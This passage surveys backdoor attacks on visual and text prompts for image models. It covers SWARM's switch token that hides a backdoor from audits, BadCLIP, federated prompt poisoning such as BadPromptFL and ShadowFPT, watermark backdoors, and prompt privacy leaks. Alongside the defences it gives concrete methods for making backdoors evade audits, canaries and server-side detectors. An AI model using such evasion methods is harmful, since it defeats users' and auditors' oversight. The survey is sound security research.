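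They did combine the two modes in one measure, the attack success rate in backdoor mode on images that a filter had accepted in clean mode. With Scale-Up as the filter, the rate was 61.75%, more than 20 percentage points higher than for the other attacks. If this is a share of all triggered images, the filter must have rejected about a third of them, since the attack normally succeeds on about 97%. But a filter with an AUC of 0.49 would also have rejected about a third of the clean images.

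### Repairs that leave the switch token alone

NAD and I-BAU try to remove a backdoor by further training. In NAD (neural attention distillation), the defender first trains a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the suspect model to attend to the same parts of an image as the copy. I-BAU alternates between finding a pattern that causes many errors and training the model to answer correctly despite it. Yang, Bai and colleagues gave the defender 1,000 extra clean images and allowed changes to the prompt but not to the backbone.

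SWARM's attack success rate stayed above 96% on all four datasets after NAD and above 97% after I-BAU. SWARM and BadNets differed most on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. BadNets' success rate there fell from 50.93% to 10.09% with NAD and 9.25% with I-BAU, while SWARM's was 97.15% and 99.65%. Ordinary further training on clean images also left SWARM's success rate at about 96% or 97%.

According to the paper's appendix, these defences act on the model in clean mode. The defender therefore changes the 50 ordinary tokens, and the host then adds a switch token that the repair never touched. The token's continued success is still informative, because the provider trained it to work with the original tokens, which the repair has altered. An API user could not carry out either repair without the host's help.

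### Why a host would bother with a backdoor

An obvious objection to SWARM is that the host could return wrong answers without a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a hypothetical bank that orders a loan classifier from a dishonest company, which uses a backdoor to keep some power over the model after delivery. A SWARM host never gives the model away, so this reason for a backdoor doesn't apply. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include made-up outputs, which require no machine learning, among the abuses that customers of a hosted model should be able to detect.

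Unlike random wrong answers, a trigger lets the host target a specific picture. The host may see only a stream of pictures from the user's server, without knowing who submitted them or which ones matter. An accomplice can mark the right picture with the trigger and choose when to submit it, and the host only has to keep the backdoor switched on that day.

The trigger also protects the attack from spot checks. A user can mix ordinary queries with canaries, which are images whose correct answers the user already knows. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the probability that k canaries expose a host that falsifies m out of n answers as

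1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k,

where q is the probability that the host fails to recognise a canary. If the host falsifies 1% of answers at random and recognises none of the canaries, 100 canaries expose it 63% of the time. But the formula assumes that a canary is as likely to receive a false answer as any other image. When only images with the trigger get false answers, the user's canaries are safe from them and reveal nothing.

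However, both advantages come from the trigger, which ordinary server code could also detect. The switch token only makes the attack easier to hide from auditors. The host could even give auditors its 50 ordinary tokens, because they contain no working backdoor. The objection is largely right for a host that nobody inspects, since SWARM adds little to what such a host can already do.

Yang, Bai and colleagues offer a different justification, using the example of a self-driving car. The attacker turns on the switch when the car starts, and a trigger in the street then sets off the backdoor. They argue that recognising a particular scene would be harder for the attacker than using a trigger. Their experiments do not support this example, because SWARM's trigger is very different from an object in the street. It is noise added to every pixel of a digital image, so the attacker would need access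 to the images between the camera and the model.

### What a user can check from outside

According to Yang, Bai and colleagues, checks cost too much for users to run them often, so a check will rarely coincide with an attack. Even a check run during an attack could easily miss it, because the switch lowers accuracy by only 1.55 percentage points on average. A user would need roughly 7,800 labelled test images to detect a drop of that size four times out of five. On CIFAR-100, the difference was five images in 10,000.

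Researchers who study audits have described the same problem more generally. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), a platform shows the auditor one model and later replaces it with another that gives the same answers on the audited inputs. SWARM achieves nearly the same effect with one token. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) suggests that customers test cloud providers before using them, on the stated assumption that an honest provider will not turn dishonest later.

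Companies sometimes adapt to audits. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators who searched Meta's Ad Library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements they would have found. To prevent this kind of tailoring, Godinot and colleagues have the provider label a large set of inputs without knowing which labels the auditor will check. A provider that wants to hide unfair treatment must then falsify many more answers. A SWARM host would pass such an audit without falsifying anything, because its answers in clean mode are honest.

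It could be more effective for the user to store every image and answer and resubmit a random selection later. If the switch is off by then, a triggered image that first received the target class will now receive the correct one. A permanent backdoor would give the same wrong answer both times, so the switch that hides SWARM during a test would expose it here. The host could evade this check by storing and repeating its old answers, and honest updates to the model would also change some answers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that stored inputs can also be searched for a fixed pattern that recurs in otherwise unrelated images. SWARM adds the same noise to every image, so repeated attacks would leave such a pattern.

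The user can also check every answer as it arrives with a filter such as TeCo or Scale-Up, which would then run while the backdoor is active. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), which introduced TeCo, reported that the filter's average accuracy on vision transformers was between 86% and 90%. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both filters against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and found less even results. The BadNets attack still succeeded 0.2% of the time with Scale-Up and 26.4% with TeCo, while the Blended attack succeeded 97.5% of the time with Scale-Up and 0.8% with TeCo.

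Xu and colleagues propose a checker called PRISM that compares each answer with the output of an independent model such as CLIP. If CLIP rates the predicted class as much less likely than some other class, PRISM replaces the answer with its own. It also learns from the incoming images what each class looks like, because CLIP performs poorly on some specialised tasks. Across the 11 attacks, PRISM reduced the average success rate from 96.4% to 0.8%, and accuracy rose slightly. It also worked on house numbers, where CLIP alone was right only 13.4% of the time. An attacker who knows about the checker can write the name of the target class on the picture, which raised the success rate to 15.6%.

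The tests did not include SWARM, but PRISM checks the answers the user receives, so a host cannot evade it by behaving well during an inspection. It should also catch many false answers that come from ordinary server code. However, the user has to run a second vision model on every image, which may make the hosted one seem not worth paying for.

### Proof from the host, or a prompt of one's own

A host could also prove which model it ran. In AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues designed for large language models, the host records intermediate results at several points in the model and sends the customer a short digital fingerprint of them at the time of each query. The customer can later choose a part of the model for secure hardware to recompute and compare. The same method could reveal an unlisted prompt token if the customer checked the first block of layers, where the token enters. Turning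 off the switch afterwards would not help the host, because the fingerprints date from the original query. Cryptographic proofs do not need secure hardware, but Jin and colleagues cite one system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single output token from a 13-billion-parameter language model.

If the backbone is publicly available, the simplest remedy is for the user to obtain the prompt and run it themselves. The provider then cannot add a token after the user has tested the prompt. The provider could still deliver all 51 tokens, but the backdoor would also be active during the user's tests. Running a prompted model takes far less computing power than training one. A user without suitable hardware could rent a server from a company with no connection to the prompt provider, and an attack would then require the two to cooperate.

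### Switches outside the host's control

Other researchers have since made backdoors depend on more than a trigger. Yang, Wen and colleagues built backbones whose backdoor stays dormant until the user has trained a prompt. *Exposing Functional Fusion* compared its own malicious prompt generator with SWARM. The closest successor, Syeda and Elmahallawy's *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), concerns robots that follow written instructions. Its trigger is a small change to the robot's reported joint positions. One code word at the end of the instruction turns the backdoor on and another suppresses it, so whoever writes the instruction controls whether the backdoor is active.

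On two tasks with a small robot arm, the attack succeeded 67% and 66% of the time with the first code word and never with the second. STRIP failed to detect it. Two other tests detected it on both tasks while it was active. One repeated the same triggered input, and the other compared the robot's movements with its normal ones.

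## Ownership marks and training data carried in prompts, 2023 to 2024

Honest developers may plant a backdoor to mark a prompt as their own, as in WVPrompt, which Ren and colleagues proposed in May 2024. Prompts can also carry information that nobody put there deliberately. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023) found that a finished prompt reveals facts about its training images.

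### How a developer marks a prompt

Backdoor marks are older than visual prompts. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) traces them to earlier work that hid a pattern in a network's parameters, which the owner could check only with access to those parameters. Later researchers used a backdoor as the owner's secret key because it shows up in the network's answers. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) defines a backdoor mark for datasets as two procedures, one that poisons the data and one that checks a suspect model for the backdoor. An attacker could plant a backdoor with the same poisoning procedure.

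The developer embeds WVPrompt in the same way as an attacker plants BadVisualPrompt, using a 4 × 4 black and white trigger in the bottom right corner. For CIFAR-10, the target class is also the same, "automobile". Ren and colleagues tested the mark on three backbones with the three label mappings that Chen and colleagues had compared. The table gives the results for BiT-M at two poisoning ratios, in per cent, with the attack success rate labelled "mark success".

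| Dataset | Label mapping | Accuracy, 1% poisoned | Mark success, 1% poisoned | Accuracy, 10% poisoned | Mark success, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed | 61.85 | 99.94 | 61.74 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Frequency-based | 84.70 | 93.96 | 84.93 | 99.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative | 73.25 | 99.16 | 70.03 | 100.00 |
| EuroSAT | Fixed | 89.93 | 71.83 | 89.61 | 99.98 |
| EuroSAT | Frequency-based | 94.24 | 87.09 | 94.81 | 99.98 |
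| EuroSAT | Iterative | 93.07 | 92.54 | 92.69 | 100.00 |
| SVHN | Fixed | 70.53 | 99.97 | 70.93 | 100.00 |
| SVHN | Frequency-based | 76.82 | 99.85 | 77.24 | 100.00 |
| SVHN | Iterative | 73.85 | 97.44 | 73.17 | 100.00 |

In most combinations of dataset and backbone, the mark lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points compared with an unmarked prompt, and some marked prompts were more accurate. But poisoning more images can lower accuracy sharply. On SVHN with the fixed mapping, accuracy fell to 63.48% when the poisoning ratio rose to 15%.

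These figures are further evidence that backdoored pixel prompts can be dangerous. In the 2023 attack, only the CLIP prompts were accurate enough to attract users. Here, a better label mapping gives an image-only backbone 94.81% accuracy on satellite images, and the backdoor works almost every time.

### Checking a suspected copy

The developer can check a suspect prompt through an API that returns only class labels. Ren and colleagues add the trigger to 100 images that do not belong to the target class, submit them and run a statistical test on the returned labels. Their null hypothesis is that the suspect prompt does not give the target class for these images. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, the developer rejects it and concludes that the prompt is a copy.

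Applying the stated rule to the reported p-values would misclassify every prompt. All 27 exact copies have a p-value of 1 and would be judged independent, while all 27 independently trained prompts have p-values below 10⁻¹⁷ and would be judged copies.

The values do make sense for a different test, which Ren and colleagues describe alongside their experiments. They send the same 100 images through the original marked prompt and the suspect prompt, then compare the two lists of labels under the null hypothesis that the lists do not differ. An exact copy returns identical labels, so p is 1, while an independent prompt returns different ones, so p is very small. Ren and colleagues then treat the very small values as grounds for accepting the null hypothesis, which reverses the meaning of a p-value.

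Even when read correctly, this comparison is a poor way to prove copying. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and a test with very few queries would seldom find one. Of the 81 fine-tuned or pruned copies, 13 have p-values below 0.01, so a conventional threshold would class them as independent. A threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ would separate all the copies from all the independent prompts, but it would not work for other numbers of queries. With 20 queries on BiT-M, independent prompts had p-values between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, so this threshold would class them as copies.

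The raw success rates support a simpler and stronger argument. If an unmarked prompt gives the target class for 10% of images with the trigger, roughly what Huang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the chance that it does so for at least 16 of 20 images is less than one in a trillion. A marked prompt would usually reach that count, even after some alteration. A high count therefore shows that the suspect prompt contains this backdoor. It also shows copying only if the developer chose a trigger that nobody else would use, and a black and white block in the corner is a common choice.

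### What survives fine-tuning and pruning

A thief may try to remove the mark. Ren and colleagues trained marked prompts on clean images for ten more epochs (passes through the data), and the mark's success rate stayed above 82%. Accuracy changed by no more than three points in 92% of cases. They also tried pruning, which sets the smallest values in the prompt to zero. This made little difference until they had pruned about 40% of the values on each side separately, or 50% across the whole border. At 70% to 90%, the mark's success rate and the prompt's accuracy both fell sharply, so pruning enough to remove the mark also makes the prompt much less useful.

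The same results suggest that a short round of further training would not help a user remove a malicious backdoor. A longer round might, since the one tested was very short. On CIFAR-10, it ran for ten epochs on 5,000 images, which is 1% of the original training on clean images (100 epochs on 50,000). *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* notes that most backdoor-based watermarking schemes claim robustness with little theoretical guarantee.

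### An honest backdoor is still a backdoor

A user or auditor who finds a backdoor could ask the provider what it is for, but a malicious provider would call it an ownership mark, just as an honest one would.

The mark is also a security weakness because anyone who learns its trigger can exploit it, and the ownership check may reveal the trigger. A host that stores the queries it receives would have 100 images with the same block in the corner, and its system would have labelled nearly all of them "automobile". The host, or an employee with access to the records, could use the trigger against every customer of that prompt.

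Telling all customers about the trigger would let them filter it out, but would also let any of them exploit it. *SWAP* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the developer register the prompt and its mark with a trusted third party, and uses timestamps to settle competing claims. An auditor could also use such a registry to identify a suspicious backdoor as a known mark. But registration could not guarantee that the developer would never misuse the mark, and a malicious provider could register a backdoor too.

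A backdoor mark may also lead to false accusations. Yang, Sun and colleagues added faint adversarial noise to images until CLIP, without any learned prompt, misclassified them. CLIP often misclassified the same images when it used learned prompts that they had trained separately, usually choosing the same wrong class. A dishonest developer could register these images as a mark and use them to falsely claim a prompt that somebody else had made.

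### Marks that leave the answer unchanged

Yang, Sun and colleagues trace both problems to the fact that a backdoor mark forces a wrong answer. Their alternative, SWAP, uses CLIP's ability to score any class name that a person types in. The developer invents names such as "Target 1" to "Target 4" and trains the prompt to score them in a secret order on every image. The training loss includes the term

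Σ max(0, ε − (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ)),

where zᵢ is the score of the i-th invented class and ε is the smallest permitted gap between neighbouring scores. The term is zero once every score exceeds the previous one by at least ε. Another term rewards correct answers on the real classes, so the invented ones should stay below the correct class.

To check a suspect model, the developer adds the invented names to the model's list of classes and submits ordinary images. An unmarked prompt should produce the secret order of four names by chance about 4.2% of the time (1 in 4! = 24). In tests on three datasets, independent prompts produced it for 1.4% to 7.1% of images and marked prompts for at least 99.36%. Marking caused almost no loss of accuracy, and five queries were enough for a significant result. Forgery was also harder. Images that an attacker tuned to produce the order on two prompts did so at least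 88% of the time on those prompts but no more than 7.2% on a third.

The mark survived an attempt to overwrite it, but the thief's own mark then worked too, which is why the timestamps matter. It also survived training designed to remove it. The main advantage for users is that someone who learns the secret order cannot use it to force a wrong answer. The check requires an API that returns probabilities and accepts new class names, so a host could block it by returning only the top class.

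*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the forced answer but restricts who can trigger it. A verification circuit next to the network checks the image for a valid digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce one, so knowing that the mark exists is not enough to exploit it. A border of pixel values cannot contain such a circuit, so the method is better suited to a developer who supplies the whole model than to one who sells a prompt.

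### Inferring the make-up of the training set

Wu and colleagues studied how a prompt can unintentionally leak information about its training data. In their scenario, a provider trains a prompt on its own confidential images, and an ordinary customer who receives it tries to learn about those images. The customer knows the backbone and the label mapping, as any buyer must. If the provider instead trained the prompt on one user's images and sold it to others, those buyers could try the same thing, putting the user's data at risk rather than the provider's.

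In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of men in it. The attacker first trains many "shadow" prompts on image sets of known composition, then trains an image classifier to recognise the composition from the prompts alone, supplied as pictures with an empty centre. Huang and colleagues' backdoor detector works in much the same way.

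Wu and colleagues trained 2,000 shadow prompts for each task and tested the classifier on 400 other prompts. It had to tell whether a prompt's training data contained 500 or 2,000 images, whether 30% or 70% of the people shown were men, and whether 30% or 70% were young. Random guessing would be right half the time. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the classifier identified the share of men correctly for 93% to 99.75% of prompts, depending on the backbone. On UTKFace, another set of faces, it identified the share of men correctly for 80.5% to 82% of prompts and the share of young people for 81.75% to 87.5%.

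The prompt's task may explain part of the difference between the two datasets. The CelebA prompts had to recognise lipstick, among other things, so changing the share of men also changed how often each label appeared. The UTKFace prompts classified race, which is less related to sex, but the attack still did far better than guessing. The attack can also distinguish between five shares of men, from 10% to 90%. On CelebA, it chose the right share for 90.25% of prompts.

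The classifier identified the size of the training set correctly every time when it had two options, and 95.4% of the time when it had six. It may have detected how long the training lasted instead. Every prompt in the main test was trained for 50 passes over its images, so a set four times as large also meant four times as much training. Wu and colleagues varied the number of passes for the shadow prompts between 30 and 70, with little effect, but this does not settle the question because prompts trained on the larger set still received much more training than those trained on the smaller one.

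A company could carry out the attack, since 400 shadow prompts worked almost as well as 2,000. The attacker needs the same backbone and images similar to the confidential ones, and the images are harder to get. With a different kind of image, the classifier did little better than guessing the shares of men and young people. A competitor is therefore a more plausible attacker than a stranger.

### Inferring whether an image was used

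In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular image was in the training set. The attacker must already have the image, so the method does not recover unknown images. The result can still be sensitive. Wu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that diagnoses COVID-19 from CT scans. If a prompt's training set came from the patients of one clinic, membership would reveal that someone had been treated there.

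A model usually does better on images from its training set than on new ones, and the attack exploits this difference. For each of four datasets, Wu and colleagues took 8,000 images, trained the target prompt on 2,000 and held out another 2,000. The attacker received the remaining 4,000 and trained a shadow prompt on half. The attacker then compares the shadow prompt's results on the two halves to set a threshold for each class, and applies these thresholds to the target prompt. The best measure combined how certain the prediction was with whether it was correct. Using it, the attack correctly classified up to 93.20% of images as members or non-members of the training set, with the highest result on a set of Asian faces labelled by age.

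An even simpler attack needs no shadow prompt. The attacker guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the prompted model classifies it correctly. If members and non-members are equally common, the attack is right with probability

½ · a_train + ½ · (1 − a_test) = ½ + (a_train − a_test)/2,

where a_train and a_test are the model's accuracy on training images and on new images. The gap between them measures overfitting, and every two points of overfitting add one point to the attack. Hergenröther and Orvieto's texture prompts, for example, classified at least 99% of their training images correctly but only 62% to 71% of new ones. This attack would be right at least 64% of the time against the best of them and 68% against the worst.

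The stronger attacks also depend on overfitting. Across datasets and backbones, the correlation between overfitting and attack success was 0.89. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the threshold attack fell from 86.60% to 64.00% when the training set grew from 2,000 images to 5,000. The typical customer of a prompt service has few images and is therefore at greater risk.

Unlike property inference, membership inference does not require similar data. Attackers who trained their shadow prompts on faces still achieved about 86% against a CIFAR-10 prompt. The backbone matters more than the data. When attackers used the wrong backbone, the threshold attack against CelebA prompts on a vision transformer fell from 86.00% to between 77% and 79%, and it failed completely with some other combinations. The simple attack was unaffected because it uses no shadow prompt.

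If few of the tested photographs were in the training set, most of the photographs flagged as members would be false positives. Among 100,000 photographs with 2,000 members, an attack that misclassifies 7% of members and 7% of non-members would flag 1,860 members and 6,860 non-members. The attack is more dangerous to someone whose photograph the attacker already has reason to suspect was used.

### Hiding the training data with noise

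The easiest defence is for the provider to add random noise to the finished prompt. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 reduced membership inference to nearly random guessing, even when the attacker anticipated the defence and added noise to the shadow prompt. The prompt's accuracy was 41.40% at that noise level and fell to 29.70% at 0.8. Wu and colleagues call this a decent trade-off, but few customers would want a prompt with either accuracy.

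Noise did not stop property inference without making the prompt useless. On CelebA, increasing the noise eventually reduced the prompt's accuracy from 33.95% to 10.55%, which is worse than guessing among the eight classes. Attackers who trained on noisy shadow prompts could still infer the size of the training set when the noise was five times the level that barely affected their other results. A property of the whole training set influences the prompt through thousands of images, so it is harder to hide than the presence of a single image.

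Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee for individual images. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one image and any set S of possible prompts,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean that adding or removing one image hardly changes what the trainer might produce. Wu and colleagues tried the standard method, which limits each image's influence on a training step and adds noise to it. The prompts lost too much accuracy even at ε = 20, where the guarantee is almost meaningless because e²⁰ is about 485 million.

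Other designs may lose less accuracy. *Exploring the Benefits of Visual Prompting in Differential Privacy* (2023) trains several prompts on sensitive images and has the prompted models vote on labels for public images. It adds noise to the vote and trains a "student" model on the resulting labels. A provider could release the student and keep the prompts, but the customer would receive a model instead of a small prompt. Tran, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Prompt Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models*, add noise while training text prompts for CLIP. They confine part of the noise to a compressed version of the prompt to limit the loss of accuracy.

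The leak may also be much smaller for other kinds of prompt. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) reports a membership attack on text prompts learned from film reviews for the language model RoBERTa. The attack's AUC was 0.561, where 0.5 is random guessing, and differential privacy with ε = 8 reduced it to 0.526. This does not show that pixel prompts have become safer, because the model, data and attack were all different.

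### If the provider resells the prompt

The experiments suggest that a user who sends a provider 2,000 photographs should object to the provider selling the resulting prompt to others, or at least ask questions before agreeing, even though the prompt file contains no photographs. A buyer with similar pictures might work out roughly who is in the user's collection, and a buyer who has one of the photographs could test whether it was used. Buyers could do this offline, without the user or the provider noticing.

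Before agreeing to a resale, the user can estimate part of this risk by comparing the prompt's accuracy on the images they sent with its accuracy on labelled images the provider has never received. If it scores 95% on the first set and 65% on the second, the simple attack would be right 65% of the time, and stronger attacks could do better. The user could then ask for fewer training passes, which reduced membership inference in Wu and colleagues' tests, or supply more images. Neither step would hide the make-up of the collection, so a user who must keep that confidential would need a contract that forbids resale.

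## Prompts for image-and-text models, from one provider or many contributors, 2024 to 2026

Huang and colleagues attacked CLIP through pixels added to the image. CLIP also processes text, so a provider can instead train a prompt for the text input, and that prompt can also contain a backdoor.

### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn a picture and a phrase into vectors of the same length. Its developers trained them to produce similar vectors for a picture and its own caption and dissimilar ones for mismatched pairs. To classify a picture x, CLIP compares its vector with the vector of one phrase per class. The probability of class i is

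p(i | x) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the phrase for class i, and τ is a constant learned during pre-training. When τ is small, small differences in similarity matter a great deal. With τ = 0.01, similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 make the first class e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the second. A trigger therefore needs to shift the similarities only slightly to change the answer.

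A learned text prompt replaces the words before the class name, such as "a photo of a", with trained vectors. Four vectors of length 512 contain 2,048 values, compared with 69,840 for a pixel border. In a variant called CoCoOp, a small network generates different vectors for each picture. A visual prompt here usually means prompt tokens in the image encoder, and a joint prompt has learned vectors for both the text and image encoders. Both encoders stay frozen in all these methods.

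### A text prompt that changes with the trigger

In *BadCLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024) consider a customer who gets a prompt from a malicious training service. The service uses 16 labelled images per class to train a CoCoOp-style prompt generator together with a trigger, which is noise that changes each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255. The loss balances ordinary accuracy against the backdoor, as in BadVisualPrompt.

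With a fixed text prompt, the class vectors are the same for every picture, so a trigger can change only the picture's vector. With a generator, the trigger also changes the class vectors. Bai and colleagues separated the two effects by giving the trigger to one side of CLIP at a time. The average similarity between the picture and the target class was highest when both sides received the trigger.

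They tested the attack on 11 datasets, training on half the classes in each (the "seen" classes) and testing on both halves. The table gives averages in per cent.

| Prompt | Accuracy, seen classes | Accuracy, unseen classes | Attack success, seen | Attack success, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written phrase | 69.34 | 74.22 | – | – |
| Honest fixed text prompt | 82.69 | 63.22 | – | – |
| Honest generator | 80.47 | 71.69 | – | – |
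| Backdoored fixed text prompt | 76.19 | 62.73 | 95.31 | 2.21 |
| Backdoored generator (BadCLIP) | 79.55 | 69.86 | 99.52 | 99.02 |

BadCLIP's success rate was above 99% on nine of the 11 datasets for seen classes and on eight for unseen ones. The backdoor in a generator trained on ImageNet also worked on ten other datasets, with a success rate of 100% on nine and 99.77% on the tenth, a dataset of textures.

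The results on new tasks depend on the researchers having kept the target, a class from the training set, as a possible answer in the transfer tests. A classifier whose list contains only flowers cannot answer with an ImageNet fish. The trigger therefore works on unfamiliar pictures, but the tests do not show that an attacker can force any answer from a list the attacker has never seen.

A user could also notice one drop in accuracy that is not visible in the averages. On unseen breeds of pets, BadCLIP's accuracy was 84.03%, compared with 97.69% for an honest generator and 97.26% for a hand-written phrase, which a user could easily try. On the breeds used in training, BadCLIP was only 1.33 percentage points below the honest generator, so a user who tested only those breeds would have little reason for suspicion.

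The fixed prompt in the table is less flexible, but its 95% success rate is still dangerous for a user whose classes match the training data. *BAPLe* (2024) applied a similar attack to medical image-and-text models, and Khan, Nawaz and colleagues later moved such prompts and their triggers to other medical models. The backdoors often still worked, but the results varied with the dataset and the source model. A user therefore cannot rely on switching to another backbone to disable a backdoor in the same prompt.

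Neural Cleanse looks for small patterns, and in Bai and colleagues' test on object photographs it failed to detect BadCLIP's trigger, which is noise spread across the whole image. CLIP-Inspector can find such noise, and Jindal and colleagues also used the trigger it reconstructs to repair the model. They added that trigger to a small set of clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the generator a little further. The average success rate of five attacks fell from 84.37% to 6.10%, and accuracy hardly changed. To make this repair, the user or an auditor needs the complete model and some labelled images but doesn't need to know the real trigger.

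### Training a prompt together

A group of hospitals might want a shared prompt without sending their scans to a provider. In federated prompt learning, a server sends the current prompt to all participants, called clients. Each client trains it on its own images and returns only the updated prompt. The server averages the results,

P_new = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N)/N,

and sends the new prompt out for another round. The images stay with their owners, which removes the most obvious opportunity to misuse them.

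Federated prompt learning still requires trust in a single party, because whoever runs the server can hand out a different prompt. Studies of federated backdoors usually assume an honest server and examine attacks by dishonest clients. Adding clients also raises the chance that at least one is malicious. If each of 20 clients independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, that chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

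Averaging gives each of 20 clients only a 5% share in the new prompt, but the malicious client can strengthen a backdoor every round because the honest clients' updates do little to counteract it. Their images contain no trigger, so their training does not directly penalise what the prompt does when one is present.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BadPromptFL*, using learned text prompts on eight datasets. The malicious clients trained a faint noise trigger along with the prompt and privately averaged their triggers after each round so that they all worked on the same backdoor. With a vision transformer as the image encoder and similar data on every client, attack success averaged 82.9%, ranging from 63.3% on pets to 97.5% on satellite images. Clean accuracy averaged 81.6%, compared with 81.8% without an attack. When each client held different classes, attack success averaged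 88.0%.

They also varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%. In most cases, attack success approached 100% once the share exceeded 20%, and accuracy usually changed by no more than two or three points.

Server-side defences gave inconsistent results. One defence combines several measures of how unusual an update is. It reduced attack success on satellite images to 6.17% with the transformer, but left it at 99.93% with a ResNet-50. Another, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. It reduced attack success on flowers to 4.38% with the transformer, but also reduced accuracy from 94.76% to 57.25%.

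The tests that a recipient could run on the finished prompt did no better. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.08 and 1.71 in four cases, all below its detection threshold of 2. STRIP had worked well against strong triggers in pixel prompts, but here it could not reliably separate images with the trigger from ordinary ones. This is probably because STRIP blends each image with others, which weakens faint noise more than a black and white patch.

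### Rejecting suspicious clients

Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, propose a defence that examines the clients' images indirectly. Each client sends the server the vectors that CLIP's frozen image encoder produces for its training images. The server has a small detector, trained in advance on vectors of clean and triggered images from an unrelated dataset. It calculates the share of each client's vectors that the detector flags,

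S_k = (1/n_k) Σⱼ D(zⱼ),

where n_k is the number of vectors from client k, and D(zⱼ) is 1 if the detector considers vector zⱼ poisoned and 0 otherwise. The server then excludes the m clients with the highest scores, where m is the assumed number of malicious clients.

In the main test, 25% of clients were malicious, and each used its own faint noise trigger. The table compares SABRE-FL with plain averaging and with FLAME, an older defence that groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise. All figures are in per cent.

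| Dataset | Clean accuracy, averaging | Clean accuracy, SABRE-FL | Attack success, averaging | Attack success, FLAME | Attack success, SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 77.9 | 76.6 | 41.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Pets | 94.2 | 94.5 | 16.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Textures | 65.6 | 64.9 | 34.8 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Aircraft | 32.8 | 32.1 | 93.9 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Food | 90.0 | 90.6 | 20.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Attack success was lowest under SABRE-FL on all five datasets, although FLAME came close on most. The attack was much weaker than BadPromptFL on most datasets, perhaps because the malicious clients did not share a trigger. With 32 clients, attack success under SABRE-FL rose to 24.7% on aircraft and 14.1% on textures.

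SABRE-FL was least reliable when clients had very different data. In the most uneven split, it reduced attack success on food images only from 56.7% to 37.3%, and on aircraft images attack success was higher with the defence (89.6%) than without it (81.3%). Real participants often have different data. A hospital that specialises in one disease, for example, will have unusual scans without being malicious.

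The method also relies on malicious clients to send the vectors that would expose them. A client that controls its own computer could train on triggered images and send the server only vectors from clean ones. To prevent this, the server would need a way to check that the vectors came from the images used in training.

### One malicious client in twenty

The attack in *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed only one malicious client among 20, or 5%. Its trigger is a visible 32 × 32 pixel patch in the bottom right corner, covering about 2% of a 224 × 224 picture. Before joint training, the attacker adjusts the patch so that CLIP's frozen image encoder gives any picture containing it a vector close to the target class. The malicious client then trains its copy of the prompt on ordinary and triggered images, as in the other attacks. The prompt needs to change less because the patch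 already moves the picture's vector toward the target class.

They tested text, visual and joint prompts on three datasets and took the mean result across plain averaging and eight defences. Attacks using a patch prepared on public images succeeded on average 96.42% of the time with text prompts, 97.63% with visual prompts and 98.95% with joint prompts. The table gives the percentages for visual prompts, which here are prompt tokens in the image encoder.

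| Dataset | Clean accuracy, strongest older attack | Clean accuracy, ShadowFPT | Attack success, strongest older attack | Attack success, ShadowFPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.73 | 91.68 | 37.84 | 94.25 |
| Oxford Flowers | 65.73 | 66.61 | 30.22 | 98.94 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 65.76 | 65.21 | 31.55 | 99.69 |

The visual prompts, which matter most to users of visual prompt services, were no safer than text prompts. The accuracy columns compare ShadowFPT with prompts that another attack had already poisoned, so they do not show how much accuracy a clean prompt would lose.

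As with BadVisualPrompt's learned triggers, part of the attack's success does not depend on the malicious prompt. On Caltech101, with text prompts, the prepared patch succeeded 49.75% of the time even when the client did not poison the prompt. Poisoning the prompt raised the rate by about 41 percentage points, to 90.36%.

ShadowFPT still had a success rate of 97.92% against FLAME, which had largely stopped the attack in the SABRE-FL experiments. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the malicious client's prompt staying close to the honest ones. Their two-dimensional plot shows the malicious prompt near the centre of the honest group and prompts from older attacks outside it. Such a plot can hide differences in other dimensions, but the failure of all eight defences also supports their explanation.

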